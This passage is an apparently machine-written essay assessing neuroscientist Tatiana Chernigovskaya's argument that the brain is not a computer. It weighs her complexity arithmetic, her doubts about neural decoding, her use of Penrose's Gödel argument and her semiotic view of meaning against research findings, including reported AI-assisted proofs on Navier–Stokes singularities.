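# Tatiana Chernigovskaya's argument that the brain is not a computer, and why it matters for AI

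## Who Tatiana Chernigovskaya is and what her claim says

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya is a Russian neuroscientist and linguist who directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University. Many Russians know her from public lectures and television programmes about the brain. In these and in her academic papers, she argues that the human brain is not a computer, so faster computers will not turn into human minds.

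She came to brain research from linguistics. Her official CV from about 2019, St Petersburg University's *Черниговская Татьяна Владимировна*, lists a degree in English philology with a specialism in experimental phonetics, followed by work at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry until 1998. Her first dissertation (1977) dealt with how people hear slow changes of loudness in sound and speech. Her second (1993), on the evolution of language and cognition, fell under both physiology and linguistics, and she holds doctorates in biology and in philology. In an interview about a prize for popularising science, St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), she describes her research on memory, reading, sentences that leave unclear who is doing what to whom, and the brains of simultaneous interpreters. She has also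 used eye tracking, in which a camera records where a reader's gaze rests and jumps. She says in the same interview that nothing she has done in science "qualifies as a discovery". She builds her argument about computers mostly from philosophy, semiotics (the study of signs) and other people's neuroscience, not from these experiments.

### The computer metaphor

Chernigovskaya argues against the computer metaphor, the idea that the brain is a device that takes in information, processes it by rules and produces a response. In *Нейрофизиология в поисках смыслов* ("Neurophysiology in Search of Meanings"), Chernigovskaya (2020) complains that scientists have worked under this idea for decades. She says they collect facts about neurons, groups of neurons and networks, and hope that the facts will fit together into a whole on their own.

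An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a machine can follow without insight. In long division, for example, a pupil can get the right answer by following the steps without knowing why they work. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that can carry out any algorithm. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state of the machine and the symbol it reads, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Today's digital computers are enormously faster, but they cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. Some problems cannot be solved by any of these machines. Turing proved, for instance, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

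In this strict sense, a process is non-algorithmic if no algorithm can reproduce it, however fast the machine. That is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has found the algorithm yet.

A Turing machine is a model of what a machine can calculate. It has little to do with how engineers lay out hardware, and laptops don't contain its paper tape. Chernigovskaya treats the computer metaphor as a continuation of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through links between stimulus and response. But psychologists took up the metaphor in the 1950s and 1960s partly to get away from behaviourism. A Turing machine also has internal states, so the same symbol can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. An argument against stimulus and response is therefore not yet an argument against the computer metaphor.

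### Three claims in one sentence

"The brain is not a computer" can mean at least three things:

- **Structure.** The brain's construction differs from that of a digital machine. Almost nobody disputes this, and not much follows from it. Computers simulate storms without resembling storms.
- **Non-algorithmic thought.** No algorithm can reproduce some of what the brain does. If this is true, no digital computer will ever do everything a brain does.
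- **Method.** Computation is the wrong framework for studying the brain. This could be true even if the brain does compute. A full record of the voltages in a word processor's chip would not tell anyone what the letter on the screen is about.

Chernigovskaya does not always distinguish these, and her emphasis has shifted over the years. She is fairly cautious in *Нить Ариадны и пирожные «Мадлен»* ("Ariadne's Thread and Madeleine Cakes"; Chernigovskaya, 2012), where she writes that such a complex system cannot be reduced to "digital algorithms", and that computation "in the traditional sense" does not describe how consciousness processes information. These qualifiers leave room for other kinds of computation.

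A year later Chernigovskaya (2013), in *Это не я — это мой мозг* ("It's Not Me, It's My Brain"), called the computer metaphor irrelevant "in its present form" for several reasons. The meaning of a message depends heavily on context. People reach the same memory by different routes on different days, and come across things they were not looking for. They connect objects that have little to do with each other, which helps creative work. They can manage with vague descriptions. Aristotelian logic does not come naturally to them and has to be taught, and they have a sense of humour. She adds that a computer finds an item in memory by its address, and that even when human and machine memory give comparable results, nobody can be sure that the processes were the same.

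Most of this supports the claim about structure. It shows how people differed from the software of the time, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could behave as people do. By Chernigovskaya's own account, part of the contrast has since weakened. In 2013 she attributed the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov to the brute enumeration of moves. In *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе* ("More on Brain and Semiosis"), Chernigovskaya (2021) describes the program AlphaZero, which beat its rival Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. She concludes that the gap between intuition and logic has closed.

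Chernigovskaya also makes the stronger claim, about non-algorithmic thought, in the 2013 essay, where she says that the brain combines algorithms and learning with "non-computable layers". Yet earlier in the same essay she writes that all cognitive processes consist of receiving and processing information "by certain rules and algorithms". She had credited nearly the same sentence to the philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky in the 2012 essay, but in 2013 she asserts it herself. It is hard to see how both statements can be true, because if every cognitive process follows algorithms, the non-computable layers must be doing something other than cognition.

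Chernigovskaya makes all three claims within two pages of her 2020 note. She says that the human brain "is not built like a Turing machine" (structure), that its highest achievements in art and science are "not algorithmic", and that scientists who study neural networks "mechanistically", hoping to understand the mind, are on "the wrong path" (method). She does not argue from one claim to the next. In the longer version, *Нейронаука в поисках смыслов* ("Neuroscience in Search of Meanings"), published in the journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, Chernigovskaya (2021) repeats the sentence about the wrong path but drops the word "mechanistically". Without that word, her objection covers any attempt to understand the mind by studying neural networks, not just one way of studying them. In 2013 she had still been optimistic that neurophysiologists could find patterns of brain activity, or "melodies", for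 the higher human functions, instead of looking for their places in the brain as they once had.

Her other 2021 paper mostly supports the claim about method. In it, Chernigovskaya writes that meanings matter more than the algorithm, and that the brain contains no stable objects, only many-dimensional clouds nested in one another according to a brain mathematics "as yet unknown to us". That mathematics may well turn out to be computable, so the fact that it is unknown doesn't support the claim that thought is non-algorithmic.

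The sentence "Our brain is not a computer" comes from a lecture to the Russian Association for the Promotion of Science. St Petersburg University's account of the lecture, *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain*, is undated. It calls the physicist Roger Penrose a 2020 Nobel winner, so it was written after October of that year. It also includes the headline of another university item, *Separating sciences by branch should be left in the 20th century*, dated 22 June 2021, so the university probably published the account that summer or later. The exact date of the lecture is unknown.

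In context, the sentence is about creativity. Just before it, Chernigovskaya remarks that a slide rule is not a tool for making discoveries. Her claim takes its strongest form elsewhere in the lecture, where she reports Penrose's view that some brain procedures are not algorithmic, which would make it "fundamentally impossible" to model complex functions. She has not held to this consistently. RIA Novosti's *The gap between AI and natural intelligence remains unbridged* reports that she told a later conference that nobody had yet closed the semantic gap between artificial and natural intelligence, and that "the key word is 'yet'". That implies the gap could be closed, but if human thought is strictly non-algorithmic, digital machines, at least, could not close it.

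### What she does not deny

Chernigovskaya does not deny that the brain produces the mind. In the 2021 paper on neuroscience and meaning, she sees "no serious grounds to deny" that neural networks generate all mental states, conscious and unconscious. In the lecture, immediately after saying that the brain is not a computer, she calls it "this gigantic neural network", by which she means living tissue, not the software of the same name. But she thinks a complete account of neurons and their connections would still leave out what it is like to have the mental states they generate.

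Chernigovskaya leaves open the possibility that machines could think and have an inner life. In the introduction to *Чеширская улыбка кота Шрёдингера* ("The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat"), her book on language and consciousness, Chernigovskaya (2017) accepts that if consciousness is a function of complexity, artificial intelligence with goals, plans and emotions will arrive in the foreseeable future. She also expects quantum computers, which work on different principles from present machines, to change the situation.

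### The brain as baroque

Chernigovskaya suggests baroque art as a better picture of the brain than the computer. The word "baroque" may come from the Portuguese for an irregular pearl, and she likes the association because a pearl needs a grain of sand to form around, and great art often starts with something that breaks the rules. In a short table, she describes the Renaissance as static, flat, clear, rational and linear, and the baroque as moving, deep, blurred, irrational and "holographic". She thinks scientists used to imagine the brain in Renaissance terms and are now beginning to notice its baroque features.

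Her main example is Caravaggio, the Italian painter who lit a few figures sharply and left much of the canvas dark. She argues that the brain likewise picks faces and objects out of the background and brings out unusual features of the world. She also borrows the art historian Viktoria Markova's distinction between two styles used by some baroque painters, a loose, unfinished one for connoisseurs and a painstaking one for the ignorant, in which the viewer could count every hair. Chernigovskaya links the painstaking style with imitation, and argues that AI builders model their systems on the brain's imitative functions and miss its capacity to improvise.

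From this comparison she moves to a larger claim, that the brain creates information as well as processing it. One of her examples is the well-known drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. The lines stay the same while the interpretation changes, so the viewer must be contributing something. This is a good objection to the idea that the brain is a passive receiver, but a weaker one to the idea that it computes. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, many psychologists have treated perception as a kind of inference, in which the brain uses what it already knows to fill in incomplete signals. A program with stored expectations can do a simple version of this.

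She also draws a research method from the comparison. Archaeologists judge the minds of early humans by the tools they left behind, and Chernigovskaya wants neuroscientists to treat art in the same way. She proposes that they read the letters and diaries of artists and scientists, and study drafts and sketches, alongside brain scans and recordings from neurons. Eye tracking is the most practical part of the proposal, because it lets an experimenter record how people read the same text with different priorities. In the lecture, she also cites scans of jazz musicians improvising, which suggest to her that creative thinking needs looser control by focused attention and a larger role for the networks behind imagination. Elsewhere, though, she treats results from the same kind of scanner as irrelevant. Perhaps the fairest reading is that neuroscientists should use the humanities to decide what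 to look for, which is close to how she puts it herself.

This has some merit as a research programme. For ethical reasons, scientists do most of their fine-grained experiments on animals, but animals don't make sketches for paintings. Drafts are especially useful because they preserve some of the steps between the first idea and the finished work.

The baroque comparison is not a testable theory as it stands. Chernigovskaya names no measurement that would distinguish a baroque brain from a Turing machine, and software can also pick a face out of a dark background. Her own remark about memory also weakens the comparison. If similar results do not show that two processes are the same, then a finished painting cannot show by itself what process produced it, or whether that process was algorithmic. Caravaggio's brain may also not be a reliable guide to other people's brains.

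### The argument in steps

Chernigovskaya does not set her argument out as a list in any of these works. Putting them together gives something like this:

1. **Complexity.** The human brain is the most complex system known. Its networks differ in kind from those of other animals, and individual experience shapes each one.
2. **Unknown code.** Nobody knows the neural code, the way in which activity in nerve cells stands for perceptions, words and thoughts. Recording more activity does not by itself reveal what the activity means.
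3. **Non-algorithmic processes.** No algorithm can reproduce some of what the brain does, including the thinking behind the greatest art and science.
4. **Meaning.** The brain creates meanings, and following rules for handling symbols is not enough to do that.
5. **Body.** Human thought depends on having a living body as well as a brain.

Conclusion: neither more computing power nor more data on neurons will yield a human mind.

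## Complexity, the brain's unknown code and non-algorithmic thought

### What the arithmetic counts

Chernigovskaya supports her premise about complexity with a calculation. In the lecture that St Petersburg University reported, she multiplies 85 billion neurons by five possible states and by about 10,000 connections per neuron, and calls the result astronomical:

85,000,000,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 4.25 × 10^15

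It is unclear what this figure represents. Multiplying neurons by connections per neuron gives 850 trillion connections, and multiplying again by five counts each connection once for every state its neuron could be in. The relevant number for her argument is how many configurations the whole brain can take, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two neurons with five states each have 5 × 5 = 25 joint configurations, three have 125, and 85 billion have 5 to the power of 85 billion, a number with about 59 billion digits.

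So she greatly understates her case, but the larger number doesn't help her either, because it is still finite. If a system has finitely many configurations and fixed rules, or fixed odds, for moving from one to the next, someone could in principle write all those rules in a table, and a Turing machine with a source of random numbers could follow it. The table for a brain would be too large for anyone to build, but its size alone wouldn't make the process non-algorithmic.

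Ordinary computers also have an enormous number of possible configurations. Recording one configuration of her five-state neurons takes about 25 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Bartol, Bromer, Kinney and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated from reconstructed rat brain tissue that synapses, the junctions between neurons, come in about 26 distinguishable strengths. Recording the strengths of her 850 trillion connections would then take roughly 500 terabytes, a small fraction of a data centre's capacity. These figures measure only storage and leave out everything the brain does with what it stores.

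A defender could reply that voltages in a neuron vary continuously, so the true number of configurations is infinite. But cells are noisy, and a brain could hardly rely on differences far smaller than the noise. Computers also approximate continuous systems, such as planetary orbits, as closely as anyone needs. To argue from continuity that thought is non-algorithmic, a defender would have to identify a physical process that no approximation captures.

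Her neuron count is accurate. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (2009), by Azevedo, Carvalho, Grinberg and colleagues, reports about 86 billion neurons. Her figure of ten thousand connections per neuron is reasonable for a large cell in the cortex but too high for the typical neuron, because about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells that receive only about four inputs each.

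She also tells the audience that textbooks recognised five to ten types of neuron when she was a student, and that there are now about 1,000. (The university's English text omits the word "types", giving the brain approximately 1,000 neurons.) The figure of 1,000 types may be too low. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti, Hodge, Mossi Albiach and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than three million cell nuclei by gene activity into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, some of which are not neurons. The number of types depends on how finely the cells are divided.

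The figure of five states is the weakest. Storozhuk (2018), in *Нужна ли квантовая механика для объяснения работы мозга?* ("Is Quantum Mechanics Needed to Explain How the Brain Works?"), quotes a 1973 passage by the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin that may be its origin. Anokhin credits the American zoologist Theodore Bullock with a list of "at least five" ways in which a neuron's condition can change, including excitation or inhibition, facilitation or depression, and several kinds of after-effect. A neuron can change in several of these ways at once, so they are not five mutually exclusive states.

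A single neuron is far more complicated than that. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce how one detailed model of a cortical cell turns input into output. This result supports Chernigovskaya on complexity, but the network that reproduced the cell model's behavior was itself a computer program.

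Later in the same lecture she says that creativity sets humans apart, and that scientists should be exploring this and "not the extra tens or hundreds of billions of neurons", so she does not really rest her case on the count. Her premise that human networks differ in kind from those of animals could be true, but counting parts alone can't show it.

The Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch argues in *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI* ("What We Can Learn About the Brain from AI Models", 2026) that brains need their complexity to sustain life, not to produce a mind, though he accepts that they may be the most complex structures in the known universe. His evidence is that programs surpassed people at chess and go and then mastered language. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University in St Petersburg, said in RT's *Учёный Кугаевских* (2026)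 that the best-performing networks have little in common with the structure of the brain, which is compatible with Duch's view.

Both remarks show that a system can do a great deal without being built like a brain. Duch's conclusion goes further, since Chernigovskaya would ask whether a program that plays chess and writes essays has a mind at all.

### Why finer data may not reveal the neural code

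Chernigovskaya's premise about the neural code has better support. In her 2021 paper on neuroscience and meaning, she asks what question scientists have answered when they find that the brain shows a certain pattern of activity during a certain task, and she doubts that anyone has posed one. In the 2013 essay, she calls most of the field "where-it-happens studies", which locate processes in the brain but don't provide the explanations she wants.

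Part of her reason is that each brain is individual. She borrows the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin's word "cognitome" for all of a person's individual experience as held in the brain, and writes that everyone has their own. She also has doubts because the brain lacks stable objects and its mathematics is unknown. She argues, too, that results from animals do not scale up. Here she follows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, closed to the others. If so, it is a mistake to judge animals by human standards or humans by animal ones.

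Some animal experiments support her point about stability. Driscoll, Pettit, Minderer and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, recorded the same cells for weeks in mice that ran a virtual maze they had already learned. The mice kept performing well while individual neurons gained and lost their roles in the task, so a scientist who had matched each cell to a meaning in the first week would have had to redo the matching later.

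But a group of cells can be orderly even when the individual cells are unstable. Gallego, Perich, Chowdhury and colleagues recorded neural activity in monkeys making the same reaching movements for up to two years (*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, 2020). The recorded neurons changed, but the researchers still found the same underlying pattern of joint activity once they aligned the recordings mathematically. Chernigovskaya may have something like this in mind when she speaks of clouds, in which case researchers can measure them.

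Chernigovskaya is right about animals when it comes to language, which no other species has, but only partly right about the rest. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the mechanism of the nerve impulse in squid, and physiologists use versions of their equations to model human neurons.

### Rammstein or Mozart

In RIA Novosti's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2024), Chernigovskaya says that she could tell from an image of an active brain that someone was probably listening to music, but never what kind. A scanner produces numbers that somebody has to decipher. When the interviewer asks whether she could tell Rammstein, a German metal band, from Mozart, she answers, "No, we can't," and adds that she can't imagine how it could be done. Other people's experiments can test this claim.

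Scientists had done something very close to this a year earlier. In *Brain2Music*, Denk, Takagi, Matsuyama and colleagues (2023) scanned five people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while they listened to 540 15-second clips from ten genres, including metal and classical. The team trained a model to predict a numerical description of the music from the scans, then tested it on clips not used in training. A music generator turned the predictions into sound. The generated music resembled the originals in genre, instruments and mood, but did not reproduce the melody note by note.

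Electrodes inside the skull give more detail. *Music can be reconstructed from human auditory cortex activity using nonlinear decoding models* (Bellier, Llorens, Marciano and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from 29 epilepsy patients listening to a Pink Floyd song. Of 2,668 electrodes, 347 responded to the music, and the team used their signals to rebuild a muffled but recognisable version of the song.

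Decoders also work on language. Tang, LeBel, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories. A language model generated candidates for the next words, a second model predicted the brain response to each candidate, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best matched the real scan. The decoder got most of the exact words wrong but often captured the gist. When a speaker in a story said she did not have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive.

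In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang, Pinet and colleagues asked 35 volunteers to type sentences they had just memorised, and used a program to decode the text from their brain activity. With magnetic recordings from outside the head, the program got 32 per cent of characters wrong on average, and 19 per cent for the best participants. With electrodes on the scalp, it got 67 per cent wrong. The program relied partly on brain signals that control the fingers, so this was some way from reading thoughts.

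Her statement about Rammstein and Mozart is therefore wrong as a claim about what scans can show, though more defensible as a claim about what an expert can see by looking at a picture of a brain. Her point about individual brains also holds, but only partly. Tang's decoders failed when the team trained them on one person and used them on another, but Tang and Huth (2025) later overcame much of this problem in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. They aligned a new person's brain responses with those of earlier participants after about an hour of scanning.

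Chernigovskaya has not always been so sceptical of scanners. In 2013 she wrote that MRI can show that a person is about to lie or make a wrong decision, both of which are more specific than a taste for metal.

Decoding brain activity still falls short of what Chernigovskaya means by the code. A decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds or sentences, using examples the experimenter supplies. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not how other parts of the brain use it or why a particular pattern has a particular meaning.

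### Maps of the wiring

A complete wiring diagram might seem to provide the missing rules of the brain's code. The largest attempt to link wiring to activity is *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), by the MICrONS Consortium, an American research programme. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. Researchers then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and reconstructed over 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The cube is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

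The map has already revealed some rules, such as that neurons that respond to similar features of an image connect to each other more than chance would predict. But it shows the wiring at one moment, after death, and lacks the chemical signals that change how the same circuit behaves. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986 and still cannot predict the worm's behaviour from it. Chernigovskaya's warning that more data will not by itself provide an explanation seems right here.

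The failure of standard neuroscience methods to explain the brain is not evidence that the brain isn't a computer, because those methods also failed on a known computer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied them to a simulation of the chip from an early games console as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. With access to every connection and signal, they disabled transistors one at a time, looked for transistors "tuned" to the brightness of the screen, and analysed the wiring. They found many patterns, including transistors essential to only one game, but learned very little about how the chip works.

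### Penrose's argument

Chernigovskaya relies on Roger Penrose for the premise that some thought is non-algorithmic. In an interview with Szymczak, *Kto skonstruuje myślącą istotę, będzie miał wszystkie prawa i obowiązki Boga* ("Whoever Constructs a Thinking Being Will Have All the Rights and Duties of God"), Penrose recalls that until he attended lectures on mathematical logic at Cambridge, he believed the brain carried out an algorithm.

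He changed his mind because of Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931. Gödel considered systems of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, in which a machine could check every proof. For any such system, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. A person who trusts the system can see that the sentence is true.

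In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gives a version in terms of programs that never stop:

1. Number all the programs that take a whole number as input. Write C_q(n) for program q running on the number n.
2. Let A be a procedure for finding out that programs never stop. Whenever A(q, n) stops, C_q(n) really does run for ever. A may fail to reach a verdict, but it never makes a mistake; in other words, it is sound.
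3. Run A only on pairs of equal numbers, A(n, n). This depends on one number, so it is itself a program on the list. Call it program k, so that A(n, n) = C_k(n).
4. Now let n be k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k).
5. If A(k, k) stopped, C_k(k) would run for ever. But they are the same run, so this is impossible. Therefore A(k, k) never stops, and neither does C_k(k).
6. Anyone who knows that A is sound now knows that C_k(k) never stops, and A itself can't establish this.
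7. Suppose that A contained every method mathematicians have for establishing such facts, and that they knew A to be sound. They would know something that A misses, which contradicts the supposition.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound, and that their understanding is therefore not algorithmic.

Steps 1 to 6 are ordinary mathematics. The problem is step 7, which requires mathematicians to know that their own methods are sound. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers objected that mathematicians don't know this. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms he proposed for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. People might also run on a sound algorithm that is so long and tangled that nobody could recognise it as their own or check it. In either case, a person could be a machine and still fail to see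 the truth of the sentence that the machine cannot prove.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept as beyond doubt after correction. He also offered a second argument, restated in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996). Suppose that I am the algorithm F. Since I trust my own reasoning, I also trust whatever follows from F′, the larger system formed by adding the statement "I am F" to F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, although F′ was supposed to contain everything I can work out on the assumption that I am F. So I am not F, whatever F is. This argument does not require anyone to examine and certify F beforehand.

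Penrose's argument requires people to be certain that their reasoning is sound. David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argued that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, without the assumption that the thinker is a machine. If he is right, the contradiction is a reason to reject the certainty, and people may or may not be algorithms. I think Chalmers explains the contradiction better than Penrose does, and most logicians who have written on the question also reject Penrose's conclusion. The physicist Alexander Panov nevertheless calls it a "no-go theorem" for AI in *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* (2018) ("The Prospects of Artificial Intelligence and Penrose's Theorem"), although it rests on a philosophical argument from Gödel's theorem and is not itself a theorem.

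Chernigovskaya's argument has fewer steps than Penrose's. Her 2013 essay states Gödel's theorem and says it follows "in particular" that no set of rules can capture intuition and understanding. That doesn't follow without something like step 7, which she doesn't supply. A year earlier, she had asked whether Gödel was right to "ban" a system from studying itself. He issued no such ban. His proof works because arithmetic can describe its own proofs, and it shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The 2013 essay also attributes to Penrose the view that the brain does work like a computer, but one too complex for science to imitate. That is an argument from complexity, whereas Penrose's central claim is that more complexity would not help.

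If thought is non-algorithmic, something physical must make it so. Storozhuk recounts that Penrose looked for a place in the brain where a quantum event could change the state of the whole system, and that he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff settled on microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. The usual objection is that the brain's warmth would destroy delicate quantum states before they could affect thinking.

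Storozhuk argues that complexity can explain spontaneous behaviour without quantum mechanics. That may answer a worry about free will, but unpredictable behaviour can still be algorithmic. Computers simulate the weather, for example, even though it is unpredictable. Ordinary quantum physics would not be enough for Penrose's argument either, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, however slowly. His argument requires a new physical law that no algorithm can simulate, and nobody has found one.

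### No known algorithm and no possible algorithm

In the St Petersburg University account, Chernigovskaya presents Penrose's view and then remarks that nobody has "the faintest idea" how understanding happens on a formal level. That remark describes present ignorance, whereas showing that no algorithm is possible takes a proof. Mathematicians have such proofs for precisely defined problems. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, working in Leningrad, completed the proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. People have no general method for this either. Using such a problem against the computer metaphor would require showing that brains solve every case, and there is no evidence that they do.

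Chernigovskaya's examples are less formal. In her 2025 interview with St Petersburg University, she describes asking leading art historians whether they could tell a Caravaggio from a perfect copy by eye, without X-rays or paint analysis. They said of course they could, and when she asked how, they answered, "I can just see it." She says first-class diagnosticians talk the same way.

If the experts are right about themselves, they have a skill whose rule they cannot state, just as most people can't state the rules by which they recognise a friend's walk. A machine can still learn such a rule from examples. Poplin, Varadarajan, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on eye photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which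 was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the difference was visible, so nobody could have written the rule down beforehand. Yet the trained network is an algorithm in the strict sense, a long but finite list of multiplications and additions.

The experts may also overestimate their ability to tell originals from copies. Chernigovskaya reports their confidence, not the result of a test. In 1937 the Vermeer specialist Abraham Bredius hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer, but it was a recent forgery by Han van Meegeren. A proper test would ask historians and a trained program to separate originals from copies of known origin. I am not confident that either side would win, because there are few undisputed Caravaggios to learn from. Even a clear win for the historians would only show that they were better than that program.

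### The mathematics of 2026

Chernigovskaya draws her strongest examples from the greatest human achievements. In 2013 she wrote that no Pascal or Leonardo would ever appear among the zeros and ones, because nobody had made a breakthrough in science with a well-oiled adding machine. Pascal is an awkward example, since he built one of the first mechanical calculators. Her 2020 note extends the argument to the highest achievements in general.

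There has since been a direct test in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies this.

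In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can form a singularity without an outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Terence Tao describes both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The mathematicians relied heavily on AI but did part of the work themselves, so it is weaker evidence of what machines can do alone.

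These agents ran on digital computers, so everything they did was algorithmic. If Chernigovskaya means that no algorithm can produce science of the highest rank, the Navier–Stokes proof refutes her. She could answer that the agents had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and that the dispute over credit makes it hard to say how much of the key idea was theirs. That answer has some merit, but Pascal also learned from other people, and the agents' learning was itself algorithmic.

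Penrose's claim concerns the whole range of truths that people could come to see, so no single proof, however hard, can settle it. He never said that any particular theorem was out of a computer's reach. Logicians have always known that a program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of anything that has one, but that this would usually take longer than the age of the universe. The agents' achievement was to find a proof in less than four days.

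The proofs also don't show how human mathematicians get their ideas. A brain and a data centre may reach the same theorem in quite different ways. Chernigovskaya can therefore still hold that Pascal's thinking was non-algorithmic, but she can no longer infer it from the quality of his work.

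## Meaning, understanding and the body

A computer can check the Navier–Stokes proof without knowing what a fluid is. Chernigovskaya thinks this lack of understanding separates machines from people. She regards semiosis, the making and interpreting of signs, as the brain's main work, and she thinks a machine only rearranges signs that people have made.

### The brain as a semiotic space

In her 2021 paper on semiosis, Chernigovskaya writes that the brain creates worlds that never existed before. She draws on Jakob von Uexküll's idea of separate perceptual worlds. His best-known example was the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin. Then it drops and uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. Almost nothing else in the forest means anything to it. Chernigovskaya accepts that animal brains also produce signs, within limits.

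Her other source is Yuri Lotman, a literary scholar at Tartu in Soviet Estonia, who called the whole space of a culture's languages and texts the "semiosphere". In *Universe of the Mind* (1990), Lotman defined a new message as one that nobody can derive from an earlier text by fixed rules. If one person translates a poem and another translates it back, the result will not be the original poem, because the two languages do not match and each translator had to make choices. Lotman thought that translation between different kinds of thinking inside one brain works the same way. This makes it fairly clear what Chernigovskaya means when she claims that the brain creates information.

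Machines can also satisfy this sense. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can translate the same poem differently each time. But dice are unpredictable too, so being new is not enough to give a message meaning.

Chernigovskaya adds a condition for meaning that dice do not meet. She writes that no individual can produce a meaning alone, because it arises between a maker and a recipient, who usually need a comparable cultural and intellectual background. This is plausible for jokes and poems, but it makes meaning harder to locate in the brain, which is only one end of the exchange. She also repeats Lotman's remark that a text knows more than its author. If so, readers could find meaning in a text whose author understood nothing.

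Chernigovskaya has some evidence that meaning matters more than grammar. She cites *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. Word meanings account for about 12 million bits and syntax for only about 700 bits. Chernigovskaya calls the amount a child absorbs each day gigantic, but 12.5 million bits over 18 years is about 1,900 bits a day, the size of a longish text message. The proportions support her, but the method fits her argument less well because it treats meanings as something a machine could store.

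### "Only syntactically"

According to RIA Novosti, Chernigovskaya told a Moscow conference in October 2024 that the brain is a "semiotic space" and that humans think semantically, pragmatically and syntactically, "whereas AI thinks only syntactically". Syntax concerns how signs combine, semantics what they mean, and pragmatics what people do with them. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is syntactically a yes-or-no question, semantically a question about ability, and pragmatically a request for salt.

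This was already a doubtful description of how chatbots behave in 2024. When someone asks a chatbot "Can you translate this?", it normally translates the text instead of answering yes. But models have had trouble with some kinds of meaning. The philosopher Baryshnikov (2025) argues in *Семантика интенсиональных контекстов и генеративный ИИ* ("The Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI") that statements about beliefs, desires and knowledge are especially hard for them. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother. To see this, a reader has to keep track of what Oedipus believes.

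Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 such questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task, the model had to say whether a user held a belief that the user had just stated. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98 per cent right when the belief was true and 64 per cent when it was false. Yet the newer models in the study got about 95 per cent right when the false belief belonged to a third person. The errors about users' own false beliefs therefore look more like a habit of correcting the user than an inability to represent beliefs.

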